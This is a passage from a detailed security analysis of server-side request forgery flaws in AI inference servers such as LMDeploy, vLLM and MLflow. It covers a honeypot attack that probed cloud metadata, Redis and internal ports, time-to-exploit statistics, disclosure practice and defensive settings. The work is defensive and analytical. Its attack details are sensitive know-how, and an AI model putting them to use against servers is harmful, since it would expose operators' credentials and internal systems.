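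The metadata request was for the name of the machine's role. An attacker who received the name would normally use it in a second request to get the credentials. This attacker never sent one, and more than two minutes later tried Redis instead. Most likely, the decoy's response contained no role name. That may be because LMDeploy doesn't pass such text on, or because the decoy had no role. The session therefore doesn't show whether the theft would work on a real server.

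Redis normally listens on port 6379 and isn't a web service. It treats the word "GET" at the start of a web request as one of its own commands and returns an error. If LMDeploy gave the caller any sign of that error, the attacker would have known that the port was open and probably that Redis was running on it. They couldn't have read the stored data this way.

The callback address belonged to requestrepo.com, a public service that gives testers a temporary hostname and records the requests it receives. Version 0.12.3, which fixes the SSRF flaw, still downloads from public addresses, so a patched server would have made the same request. A callback therefore would not confirm the flaw, although Sysdig writes that it would. The public scanner test for this flaw also relies on a callback, so it may report patched servers as vulnerable.

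The attacker then requested the front page and `/openapi.json`, a machine-readable list of the server's endpoints. The current list, in LMDeploy's *OpenAPI Endpoints*, includes commands to abort requests, replace the model's weights and shut the server down. The attacker tried none of these, but about half a minute later sent a command to `/distserve/p2p_drop_connect`, which closes the connection between two engines.

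That command was empty. LMDeploy's documentation lists two fields for it, which hold the engines' identifiers, and a validation error as one possible reply. The decoy most likely returned that error and disconnected nothing. The attacker could still have learned from an error about missing fields that the endpoint existed and didn't require a login. Picking an endpoint from a list and sending it an empty command takes very little understanding, so the request is weak evidence for Sysdig's view that the attacker understood how LMDeploy divides work between engines.

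On November 26, after the SSRF repair, the threat-intelligence service OffSeq (2026) listed a flaw in another `/distserve` control endpoint, in LMDeploy's proxy. The flaw lets a caller exhaust the server's memory without logging in, and it affects versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0.

The attacker may have learned almost nothing from the three loopback requests at the end. On the same machine, a closed port refuses a connection at once and an open one usually answers at once, so response times would have been nearly the same. vLLM's retries stretch that difference into seconds, but the vulnerable line in LMDeploy tried each download only once. The attacker therefore needed an error message showing whether a port was open, and it is unclear whether LMDeploy returns one.

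Sysdig calls these three requests "the signature of a scripted port sweep", but they came 19 and 17 seconds apart, which is slow for a script. A script that waited for the model to finish each answer could have produced those gaps, but so could a person changing the port number by hand.

### Four ways to count the hours

Time to exploit is the interval between disclosure and the first observed attack. Sysdig reports 12 hours and 31 minutes, counting from when the advisory entered GitHub's main database. But LMDeploy's flaw became public in stages, so the figure depends on which stage is counted as disclosure.

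| Starting point | Date and time (UTC) | Interval to the first request |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the fixed version, 0.12.3 | April 8, 03:36 | 14 days |
| Advisory in LMDeploy's own repository | April 18, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| CVE record | April 20, 20:29 | 31 hours 6 minutes |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database | April 21, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

The release date comes from ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and the time of the CVE record comes from MITRE's *LMDeploy Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via Vision-Language Image Loading* (2026). OSV's entry from the Python package advisory database is later still, dated July 13, 82 days after the attack, so counting from it would make the figure negative.

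Sysdig says it left out the advisory in LMDeploy's repository because there is no easy way to search for repository advisories, so people find them only by watching particular projects. This is a fair reason, since few operators read the security page of every program they run, but an attacker may well watch a few promising projects.

The same reason doesn't justify leaving out the CVE record, which was publicly searchable more than 18 hours before the advisory reached GitHub's main database. The record named the vulnerable function and file and linked to the advisory in the repository. Sysdig's timeline includes the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, created 47 minutes after the CVE record, but Sysdig doesn't explain why its count begins later. About 31 hours is the better figure for how long the flaw had been easy to find before the attack. The 12.5-hour figure is still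 useful to a company whose scanner uses GitHub's main database, because the company had roughly that long between an alert and the attack.

Operators had less warning than the 14 days since the release suggest. The release notes listed the fix only as "fix security issues", among more than 40 other changes, and for ten days no public advisory explained what the issues were. An attacker could have found the flaw during that time by comparing the old and new code.

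The fix was also harder to install than usual. According to the project's page on PyPI, the index from which most people install Python software, LMDeploy had used up its storage there in April, so its developers couldn't upload prebuilt packages for version 0.12.2 or later and sent users to GitHub instead. PyPI now has packages for 0.12.3, but an operator who ran the usual upgrade command before they were uploaded may have stayed on a vulnerable version without noticing.

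### What the attacker took from the advisory

Sysdig believes that the attacker built the exploit from the advisory, since no exploit code was available on GitHub or in any major exploit collection. The attacker's first request is strong evidence for this, because it used the same model name, internlm-xcomposer2, and the same metadata service path as the sample request in the advisory. The path alone would prove little, because it is a standard target for anyone testing SSRF. The model name is much better evidence, because LMDeploy supports more than 30 vision-language models and an attacker who was guessing would probably have chosen another.

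The attacker had hardly anything to build, though, because the advisory's sample request was complete except for a victim's address. The advisory also had a section headed "Proof of Concept". MITRE's record includes a CISA assessment, dated almost ten hours before the attack, that lists the flaw's exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept), and NVD tags its link to the advisory as "Exploit". Sysdig is right that nobody needed separate exploit code, but because the advisory included a nearly complete attack request, the case is weak evidence that attackers can turn a bare description into a working attack within hours.

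The attacker can't have relied on the advisory alone, because it mentions neither the second model, OpenGVLab/InternVL2-8B, nor the control endpoint. The endpoint probably came from `/openapi.json`. The attacker may have copied the model name from LMDeploy's documentation, where it appears in the example command for starting a server. Redis, MySQL and the callback are all standard in SSRF testing, so anyone who had done it before would know them.

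It is also uncertain which copy of the advisory the attacker read. If the copy in the project's repository had the same text, the attacker could have read it as early as April 18. The ten requests don't show whether the attacker prepared for three days or first saw the advisory that evening.

### Why the attacker named two models

Sysdig suggests that the attacker knew some vision-language models refuse suspicious inputs, and tried a second model in case the first refused.

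A refusal by the model could not have prevented the SSRF, because the engine downloads the picture before the model runs. A refusal would matter only if the download were a real picture and the attacker wanted it described. None of the six addresses was likely to return a picture.

The details of the session don't fit the theory well either. Sysdig writes that the attacker alternated between the two models, but it names the second model in only one of the requests it lists. That request had no image_url field, so it contained no suspicious address for a model to refuse.

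A simpler explanation is that the attacker didn't know which model the server was running. A chat request has to name a model, and a server may reject a name it doesn't recognise before it downloads anything. Sample code in LMDeploy's *Multi-Modal Inputs* asks the server for its list of models and uses the first. The attacker never asked for the list. They used the name from the advisory, and later sent a text-only request with the name from the documentation, which would have shown whether the server accepted it.

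Sysdig could still be right, because its claim is about what the attacker believed, and the attacker may have misunderstood how the engine works. But the requests contain no evidence of that belief, and operators shouldn't conclude that a model more inclined to refuse would have protected the server.

### What one decoy can show

The session is good evidence that at least one person was ready to use the flaw within 31 hours of the CVE record, but it doesn't show that anyone broke into a real LMDeploy server. Sysdig identified no victim. The phrase "attackers exploited" in its article's headline refers to one session against a machine that Sysdig had set up to be attacked.

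The session also doesn't show when attacks began. A honeypot can't record anything before it goes online, and Sysdig appears to have deployed this one only after the advisory reached GitHub's main database. An attack on a real server on April 19 would not appear in Sysdig's records. The true time to exploit could therefore be shorter than the figures in the table, whichever starting point is used, but it can't be longer unless the honeypot's clock was wrong.

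How the attacker found the decoy is unknown. The first recorded request was already an attack, so the attacker had either located the server beforehand, perhaps from another address or through a search engine, or sent the same request to many servers at once. The later requests appear to target this one server, but the decoy couldn't record what the attacker did elsewhere.

A single session is also a poor basis for an average. If the attacker had started a few hours later, or if Sysdig had used a different network address, the figure could have been 20 hours, or there might have been no attack to report. Because Sysdig published its account on the day of the attack, it can't show whether other attacks followed.

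Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, and its article recommends the product's rules for detecting requests for cloud metadata, so it has a commercial reason to make the threat look fast and sophisticated. There is still little reason to doubt the log of requests, which is specific and includes details that don't help Sysdig's case, such as the request without a picture. Its interpretation needs more caution, because Sysdig timed the attack from the latest of the four disclosure events and preferred explanations that implied a more skilful attacker for both the second model and the control endpoint.

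### Later reports

No independent account of another attack on LMDeploy seems to have appeared since. The Hacker News (2026) covered the April session but relied on Sysdig's account. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting lmdeploy package, versions [,0.12.3)* (2026), an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, lists the flaw's exploit maturity as "Attacked". Snyk published the entry two days after Sysdig's article, so the label may well refer to the same session. On its own machines, OX Security tested the redirect flaw that bypassed the April repair, and it reported no attack that used the flaw.

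CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by mid-May, according to a vulnerability tracker's copy of the NVD entry. The same copy gives a score of 2.9% under the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Snyk later listed a score of 8.7%, higher than those of 93% of known flaws. The score can rise without anyone having seen a second attack.

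## How quickly such flaws are attacked and repaired

Sysdig's time to exploit for LMDeploy, 12 hours and 31 minutes, is one of several such figures that security companies have published for AI software. The companies measure from different events, which can change a figure by days.

### Time to exploit in other AI software

The table groups the figures by starting point, so that each product can be compared with others timed the same way.

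| Starting point | Product | Flaw | Time to first observed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory on GitHub, stage not specified | marimo | Remote code execution | 9 hours 41 minutes |
| Advisory on GitHub, stage not specified | Langflow | Remote code execution | About 20 hours |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database | LMDeploy | SSRF | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database | LiteLLM | SQL injection | 36 hours 7 minutes |
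| Advisory in the project's repository | LMDeploy | SSRF | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Advisory in the project's repository | LiteLLM | SQL injection | 127 hours 10 minutes |
| CVE record | LMDeploy | SSRF | 31 hours 6 minutes |
| CVE record | MLflow | SSRF | "Within hours" |
| First public disclosure | MLflow | SSRF | About 15 days |

marimo is a notebook program for writing and running Python code, and Langflow is a tool for building AI applications from ready-made blocks. Both had flaws that let a stranger run code on the server without logging in. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes an attacker who confirmed that the flaw worked, left, and soon came back to read a file of fake cloud keys. Another 125 addresses probed the marimo decoys in the first 12 hours, but none of them used the flaw. Six addresses attacked the Langflow decoys within 48 hours, according to Sysdig's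 *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Four of them sent the same code, so there were probably fewer than six attackers.

LiteLLM's flaw was an SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands into text that the program passes to its database. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, measured the time to attack from when the advisory entered GitHub's main database, because that is when defenders' tools pick it up. By then the advisory had been in LiteLLM's repository for almost four days. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* also accurately puts the attack "days after public disclosure", but it refers to the repository advisory.

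Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, compares LiteLLM's 36 hours with marimo's interval, which is just over a quarter as long. But Sysdig doesn't specify whether marimo's advisory time is when the advisory appeared in the project's repository or in the main database. If it's the repository, the comparable LiteLLM figure is 127 hours, which is 13 times marimo's interval.

MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, is the closest match to LMDeploy. It too checked the original address and then followed redirects without checking where they led. Its flaw is more useful to an attacker because the server's function for testing webhooks (addresses that it notifies when something happens) returns the text of the reply to the caller. The reply doesn't pass through an image decoder, so an attacker can read credentials from a metadata service directly.

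The security company watchTowr saw attacks on MLflow within hours of the CVE assignment, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) shows that the CVE record appeared on August 17, 2026, at 21:16 UTC and that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities two days later. But the flaw had been public since August 2, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). Attackers may have ignored it for two weeks, or watchTowr may have started looking for attacks only when the CVE record came out. SecurityWeek writes that attackers have used the flaw to steal credentials, but the watchTowr researcher quoted by Cyber Daily says only that honeypots recorded attempts to extract them.

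These intervals are better evidence of how soon an attack can come than of how soon one usually does. As with LMDeploy, Sysdig set up its marimo and Langflow honeypots only after the advisories, so the true intervals may be shorter. But a company has little reason to write about a honeypot that nobody attacked, so the table is missing the flaws that attackers ignored.

Attacks on AI software have continued since then. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports that by November 26 CISA had listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. The flaw lets strangers write files anywhere on the server.

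### SSRF attempts against Ollama

People were testing Ollama for SSRF before the flaw had a CVE number. Ollama downloads models from whatever registry the caller names, so a caller can direct it to any server. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a campaign from October 2025 to January 2026 in which callers gave Ollama honeypots the addresses of callback servers. The flaw was later numbered CVE-2026-5530, so the time to exploit would be negative if measured from the CVE record.

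At most 10,934 of the 91,403 attack sessions in GreyNoise's headline figure belonged to the SSRF campaign, and 1,688 of those occurred in 48 hours over Christmas. The other 80,469 came from two IP addresses used to search for servers that would give free access to commercial models, which is unrelated to SSRF. The SSRF sessions came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, so the attackers probably shared a tool.

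GreyNoise thinks the callers were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who are paid for finding flaws. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* (2026) attributes similar requests in March and April 2026 to attackers. Zenity's honeypots received only a few dozen of these requests, from three addresses. Several security services had flagged those addresses as malicious, and one was an exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The Tor address is weak evidence of bad intent because many unrelated people share it.

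The callers, whoever they were, only tested whether a server would contact an outside address, which Zenity Labs calls reconnaissance, "not yet exploitation". Ollama's SSRF flaw was under attack for months if these callback tests count as attacks, but neither company recorded an attempt to reach an internal system.

### How many flaws attackers use

Most published flaws never appear in any record of attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which VulnCheck first found evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio fell because published CVEs grew by 45% over the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws grew by 10%.

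The 1.4% comes from dividing 495 flaws, many of them years old, by the number of new CVEs, so it doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. About 200 flaws showed evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication. If 495 is 1.4% of the total, there were roughly 35,000 new CVEs, and attackers used about 0.6% of them within a month.

Counts also depend heavily on who keeps the catalogue. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 exploited flaws and gives CISA's total as 82. CISA is also slow to add flaws. It added Langflow's on March 25, a week after the first attack (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaw*, 2026), and marimo's on April 23, two weeks after the first attack (GCVE, 2026). VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 flaws in the half-year, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

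Only 28 of the 495 flaws were in AI products. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) names the products' developers, including MLflow, Ollama, LiteLLM, Langflow and InternLM, which makes LMDeploy. VulnCheck added LMDeploy's flaw on April 22, the day Sysdig published its account, so the entry is probably based on that one session with a decoy.

vLLM isn't, although its developers had disclosed several SSRF flaws by then. This is mild evidence that attackers had left those flaws alone, or at least hadn't used them often enough for anyone to notice. For SGLang, the list provides no evidence either way, because CERT/CC published its flaws a month after the period ended.

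CISA's assessment of vLLM's parser flaw, CVE-2026-25960, gives the exploitation status as "none" in MITRE's *SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM* (2026). CISA wrote the assessment on March 10, 18 hours after the record appeared, and had not revised it when Red Hat updated another part of the record in July. Because it covers less than the first day, it is weak evidence that the flaw has gone unexploited. LMDeploy's flaw would also have been rated "none" after 18 hours, since the first known attack came 31 hours after its CVE record appeared.

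### Whether attacks are getting faster

Two published medians for time to exploit differ too much to be measuring the same thing. Sysdig's Langflow article cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs, whose median fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Garrity's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

VulnCheck groups flaws by the date evidence of exploitation appeared, so a flaw from 2016 that was first attacked in 2026 counts as a ten-year delay in the 2026 data. Sysdig doesn't explain how the Zero Day Clock groups them. If it uses the year of disclosure, attacks on flaws from recent years will look faster than they really are, because a flaw from 2024 that attackers will first use in 2030 isn't in the data yet.

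VulnCheck's counts allow a closer look at the fall from 120 days to 80. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day, or exploited before publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
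| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. Garrity also concludes that early exploitation is holding steady.

But the rate of attacks that began 1 to 31 days after publication nearly doubled, with 75 in six months against 80 in the whole of 2025. These attacks matter most for the dispute about advisories, because only attacks that begin after publication could have drawn on the advisory. Some of the increase must come from the larger number of CVEs, and better detection may account for more of it. Rapid7 (2026), using a much smaller set of severe flaws, also reports a shrinking interval. It counted 146 exploited flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

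### Forecasts for new flaws

Some companies decide what to fix first by using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. EPSS gave LMDeploy's flaw a 0.03% chance, according to a vulnerability tracker's copy of the MITRE record. About 91% of known flaws had a higher score. The tracker's page shows that VulnCheck already listed the flaw as exploited. The EPSS estimate rose only later.

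MLflow's flaw also had a low score, 0.35%, in CraftedSignal's *MLflow Tracking Server Unauthenticated Full-Read SSRF via Webhook Delivery* (2026). CraftedSignal last updated that page on August 19, the day CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

Neither case proves that the forecasts were badly calibrated. If 10,000 flaws each have a 0.03% chance of being exploited, on average about three will be, and LMDeploy's could be one of them. But a low estimate in the first days is a poor reason to delay a fix, because EPSS relies on signs such as published exploit code and recorded attacks, and a day-old flaw has had little time to produce any.

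### Does AI shorten the interval?

Sysdig infers from the speed of the marimo attack that attackers are using AI to read advisories and build exploits. This is possible only if advisories describe flaws in enough detail and models can turn that detail into a working exploit.

The advisories contain enough detail. marimo's gave the path of a terminal that required no login, Langflow's gave the path and explained how to insert code, and LMDeploy's contained almost the entire request.

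It is also plausible that models can write such exploits, since they already help to find unknown flaws, which is usually harder than exploiting a flaw whose location is public. Garrity counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had discovered with the help of AI. Attackers had used only 14 of them (1.3%), which is about the rate for all flaws, so discovery by AI doesn't seem to make a flaw more likely to be attacked.

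The cases Sysdig recorded contain much less evidence that attackers used models. The marimo attacker began with a short script, which a person could have written in a minute, and then explored the machine by hand. Sysdig judged this part "manual, not AI-driven", and the attacker mistyped a common command. The first Langflow attackers appear to have used Nuclei, an ordinary scanning program, with a privately written template. In the LiteLLM case, the attacker knew the exact spelling of the database's table names. Clark takes this as a sign that the attacker had either read the source code or had help from a language model, but the log doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which.

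An attack's speed is a poor indicator of whether an AI carried it out. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) describes a later attack on marimo in which a human operator reached a second machine eight seconds after breaking in.

AI can save an attacker hardly any time on an image_url flaw, because the exploit is just an ordinary chat request with the picture's address replaced. Suppose writing it takes a person ten minutes and a model one minute. The model then saves nine minutes of the 31 hours between LMDeploy's CVE record and the attack, or about 0.5%. The attacker must have spent the rest of those hours on other things, such as noticing the advisory or finding a server.

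AI could shorten some of those steps. A model that reads every new advisory can pick out flaws that attackers can exploit without logging in, however obscure the product. This would help explain why an attacker reached marimo so soon, even though it has only about 20,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), compared with more than 145,000 for Langflow. But a simple keyword search could do much of this too. AI probably increases the number of products an attacker can follow more than it speeds up any one SSRF attack.

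The argument is stronger for flaws that are hard to exploit. An attacker who wants to run code through vLLM's JPEG 2000 decoder has to place data precisely in the server's memory, which can take a skilled person days. A model that could do this in an hour would shorten the interval considerably.

### How long the repairs took

The comparison is between the time an attacker needs and the time operators have to wait for a fix they can install.

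| Flaw | Private report | Public disclosure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, original SSRF flaw | Date not public | October 7, 2025 | Code public in September 2025 |
| LMDeploy, original SSRF flaw | Date not public | April 18, 2026 | Version 0.12.3, April 8, 2026 |
| LMDeploy, redirect flaw | June 12, 2026 | July 18, 2026 | Code on July 20, at first without a release |
| MLflow, redirect flaw | June 12, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | Version 3.15.0 |
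| SGLang, image_url flaw | Date not public | July 30, 2026 | No fixed version on record |

vLLM's developers discussed their repair in a public pull request in September 2025, at least a week before OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through `MediaConnector` class* (2025) appeared on October 7. LMDeploy's fixed version was out for ten days before its advisory. In both cases, anyone who read code changes could work out the flaw before most operators had heard of it. An open-source project can't avoid this entirely, because the repair is visible as soon as it is part of the public code, but it can publish the release and the advisory on the same day.

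LMDeploy's redirect flaw shows the opposite problem, a private report that got no answer. George Chen reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel and waited 36 days before publishing it, according to OX Security. The developers then repaired it in two days. The repair was evidently not difficult, so they had probably missed the report or given it a low priority. The repaired code wasn't yet in a release, so publication left operators who install only released versions with a publicly known flaw and no fixed version to upgrade to.

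By coincidence, MLflow's developers received a report of nearly the same flaw on the same day, June 12. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849* credits that report to the researcher freeman-bb and notes that another, AUTHENSOR, found the flaw independently two weeks later. An attacker might also have found it, so keeping it secret for the 51 days between the first report and the disclosure was itself a risk.

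SGLang's operators had the least help. CERT/CC tried and failed to coordinate with the project's maintainers, then published all six flaws without a patch. The maintainers had begun to replace the data format behind some of the code-execution flaws, but that work doesn't affect the image_url field. Zenity Labs found no vendor patch for Ollama's SSRF flaw either, and in October The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported an unrepaired flaw in LMCache, which stores and shares KV caches for inference engines.

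Companies that get vLLM as part of a larger product wait even longer. vLLM's advisory for the parser flaw came out on March 9, 2026. The MITRE record lists fixed vLLM packages for Red Hat's OpenShift AI 2.25, and their version numbers appear to be timestamps from May 29 and July 14. If so, some customers waited about four months. On July 21, the record still listed Red Hat's AI Inference Server as affected, with no fixed version. Red Hat also wrote that it had no workaround that met its standards.

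Operators then take a median of about 20 days to install the fix, according to the same Sysdig article that reports an attack on Langflow after 20 hours. CISA gave federal agencies until April 8 to fix Langflow, three weeks after that first attack. Its newer directive, BOD 26-04, recommends deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws, according to Garrity. Even three days is longer than most intervals Sysdig recorded, so an exposed server needs protection that doesn't depend on the patch.

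### How much an advisory should reveal

Security researchers disagree about how much detail advisories should include, because attackers read them as well as defenders. Sysdig says the detail in marimo's advisory is essential for defenders and "equally useful to attackers".

Defenders need to know the name of the faulty function or path. An operator who can't upgrade marimo immediately can block the path to its terminal, but only if the advisory names it. Operators can also use the name to search old logs for signs of an attack. Leaving it out of an open-source project's advisory hides very little, since an attacker can compare the code before and after the repair. LMDeploy's vague release notes gave operators no reason to upgrade quickly.

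Publishing a complete sample request is harder to justify, since LMDeploy's attacker apparently copied from one. OX Security calls publishing a flaw together with a proof of concept "poor practice", but it also calls it "simply unacceptable" for maintainers to ignore a report for more than 30 days. It says researchers normally allow 30 to 90 days, which puts Chen's 36 days at the short end.

Supporters of samples can reply that people use them to test whether a server is vulnerable and whether a fix works, as OX Security did with LMDeploy's redirect flaw. Samples also help persuade maintainers who doubt a report.

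It is unclear how much sample requests matter to attackers. vLLM's first SSRF advisory included an example with a loopback address, and its advisory for the parser flaw included an address that demonstrates the flaw, but neither led to a recorded attack. marimo's attacker had no published exploit and needed only the path. For flaws this simple, leaving out the sample request might delay an attacker by a few minutes.

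CERT/CC disclosed the SGLang flaw without publishing an example request. Its notice names the endpoint and the image_url field and explains in one sentence what an attacker can reach. This tells operators where to put a filter, which matters more than usual because they have no patch. But anyone who has read about LMDeploy's flaw can guess how to form the request, and CERT/CC could hardly have left out the field name without making the notice useless to operators.

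## Defences and what each one stops

Operators can restrict what an inference server downloads and limit what a forged request can reach. Restricting downloads stops an attack earlier, but it relies on checks that developers have repeatedly got wrong. Limits on the network and the cloud account still work when an attacker gets past those checks.

### Moving downloads out of the engine

The safest media loader never opens a network connection, which is possible if callers embed every picture in the prompt.

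vLLM's security documentation lists no switch that turns web addresses off, but an operator can get the same effect from the allowlist, which doesn't apply to embedded data. An empty list permits every host, so the list has to contain a name that leads nowhere. Internet standards reserve the ending ".invalid" for names that must never exist. This command should therefore leave embedded pictures as the only kind vLLM accepts:

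```
vllm serve MODEL --allowed-media-domains media.invalid
```

The trick relies on how the check works and isn't a documented feature, so operators should test it after every upgrade. It also protects only code that checks the list, which the MiMoV2Omni processor didn't do before version 0.26.0. A company with its own programmers can instead replace the class that fetches media. In the vLLM 0.15.0 source code, the variable `VLLM_MEDIA_CONNECTOR` selects this class, and a company can register one that rejects everything except embedded data. The replacement wouldn't cover code that bypasses MediaConnector.

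Base64 makes each picture a third larger, which can push a request over a proxy's size limit. nginx, one of the proxies that vLLM recommends, rejects request bodies over 1 megabyte by default, and many phone photos are larger than that. Embedded pictures still need a limit on their decoded size, because a small file can unpack into an enormous image.

Some users will paste links whatever the engine accepts. A separate download service can handle them:

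1. The application sends the user's link to the download service and not to the engine.
2. The service downloads the file. It runs on a machine with no cloud role and no route to the private network.
3. The service decodes the picture and saves it again as a new PNG or JPEG file.
4. The application embeds the new file in the prompt.

An attacker can still send the isolated download service an internal address, and may even get past its checks, but the service cannot reach any internal systems. A corrupt image that exploits the decoder also harms this service rather than the GPU server. But if the service shares a network with the payroll database or has a broad cloud role, the flaw has only moved to another machine.

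### A safer download, step by step

If the engine has to download media itself, its developers can close the known bypasses by doing the following for every picture, recording and video:

1. Parse the address once, reject any scheme except "http" and "https", and rebuild the address from its parts. Use only the rebuilt address from then on.
2. Compare the host with the allowlist, if there is one, and the port with a short list such as 80 and 443.
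3. Look up all the host's IP addresses and refuse the download if any of them isn't globally routable.
4. Connect to one of those addresses without a second lookup. Keep the original name for the Host header and the certificate check.
5. Turn off automatic redirects. If the server sends a redirect, go back to step 1 with the new address, and give up after a few.
6. Count the bytes as they arrive and stop at a fixed size. Stop too if the whole download takes too long.

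Step 4 is easy to miss because download libraries look up hostnames themselves. With aiohttp, a programmer can put the check in a custom lookup function, so the library connects only to addresses that passed. But aiohttp skips the lookup if the URL already contains an IP address, so the programmer has to check those URLs separately. Step 6 is also easy to get wrong because the timeout in `requests` limits the wait for the next piece of data, not the whole download. A server that sends one byte every few seconds can therefore hold the connection open for hours.

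Step 3 would miss Azure's WireServer, an internal service that helps set up virtual machines. Microsoft gives its address as 168.63.129.16, which is outside every range reserved for internal addresses, so it passes a test for globally routable addresses. By default, firewall rules inside the virtual machine let only administrators' processes contact WireServer, which is a good reason not to run an engine as an administrator.

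vLLM does less than this list, since it doesn't check the port or the IP address. LMDeploy's repaired loader checks the IP address after every redirect but probably doesn't do step 4.

### vLLM's settings

vLLM's newest documentation tells operators to set `--allowed-media-domains` and says that the list now covers the batch runner as well as the chat server. It also suggests that they "consider" turning redirects off. The table gives the main settings and their defaults. The defaults for redirects and the picture timeout come from the 0.15.0 source code.

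| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `--allowed-media-domains` | No list, so every host is allowed | Limits downloads to the named hosts |
| `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` | 1 (on) | 0 stops the engine from following redirects |
| `VLLM_MAX_MEDIA_DOWNLOAD_SIZE_MB` | 256 | Largest single download, in megabytes |
| `VLLM_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS` | 178,956,970 | Largest picture after decoding |
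| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_CLIP_FILESIZE_MB` | 25 | Largest audio file, in megabytes |
| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_DECODE_DURATION_S` | 600 | Longest recording, in seconds |
| `VLLM_IMAGE_FETCH_TIMEOUT` | 5 | Time allowed for a picture, in seconds |

A value of 0 is the safe choice for redirects, but setting the size and duration limits to 0 removes them. An operator who sets everything to 0 to be strict therefore allows unlimited downloads.

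The download cap solves most of the memory problem described earlier, but a prompt with 20 pictures could still bring in about 5 gigabytes (20 × 256 megabytes). A cap of 20 megabytes would admit almost any photo but might block some videos, because the same setting applies to both. vLLM's documentation for version 0.19.0 doesn't mention the cap, so setting it may have no effect in older releases.

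vLLM's own sample allowlist shows how the settings can clash. It includes github.com, which redirects requests for files in its repositories to raw.githubusercontent.com. With redirects off, those pictures fail unless the operator lists the other host and callers use its address directly. For a company that keeps its pictures on one server of its own, the whole configuration is short:

```
VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0 \
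vllm serve MODEL --allowed-media-domains images.example.com
```

### Metadata services that refuse a plain GET

IMDSv2 protects a role's credentials even if the engine will fetch any address. According to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, a program has to open a session before it can read anything:

1. The program sends the metadata service a PUT request, with a header that sets how long the session may last, up to six hours.
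2. The service returns a secret token.
3. The program sends a GET request for the role's name, with the token in a header.
4. It sends another GET request for the credentials, again with the token.

A media loader can't complete step 1 because it sends only GET requests, and it can't complete step 3 because the attacker can't add a header. A token from another machine wouldn't help, since each token works only on the machine that requested it. Redirects and DNS rebinding can change where the GET request goes, but they don't turn it into a PUT request.

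AWS says this design stops "the vast majority of SSRF vulnerabilities". The exceptions are presumably flaws that let an attacker choose the request's method and headers as well as its address, which the image_url flaws do not.

IMDSv2 protects a machine only if IMDSv1 is turned off. Both versions work unless the owner requires IMDSv2, according to AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance*. Machines started from Amazon Linux 2023 images already require it, but a company's older machines may not. An account-wide default applies only to machines launched later, so the owner has to change existing ones individually.

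Disabling IMDSv1 will cut off old software that still uses it, so AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* recommends waiting until the MetadataNoToken metric, which counts requests without a token, reads zero. A company that can't wait can use a policy to reject credentials that came through IMDSv1, because AWS labels each set with the version that delivered it. An attacker could then still steal credentials with a plain GET request, but couldn't use them on the resources that the policy covers.

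### The hop limit and containers

Sysdig calls mandatory IMDSv2 the best-value control for this kind of flaw and recommends combining it with a hop limit of 1. The hop limit is a counter on the reply containing the token. Each device that forwards the reply subtracts one from the counter and discards the reply if the counter reaches zero. A program running directly on the machine receives the reply because no device forwards it. A program in a container usually doesn't, because it sits behind a virtual network inside the machine that counts as a forwarding step.

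AWS's documentation gives the opposite advice for containers. It suggests a hop limit of 2, because an engine in a container may need the instance's role to load its model. AWS's *IMDSv2* says that Amazon Linux 2023 images default to 2 for this reason.

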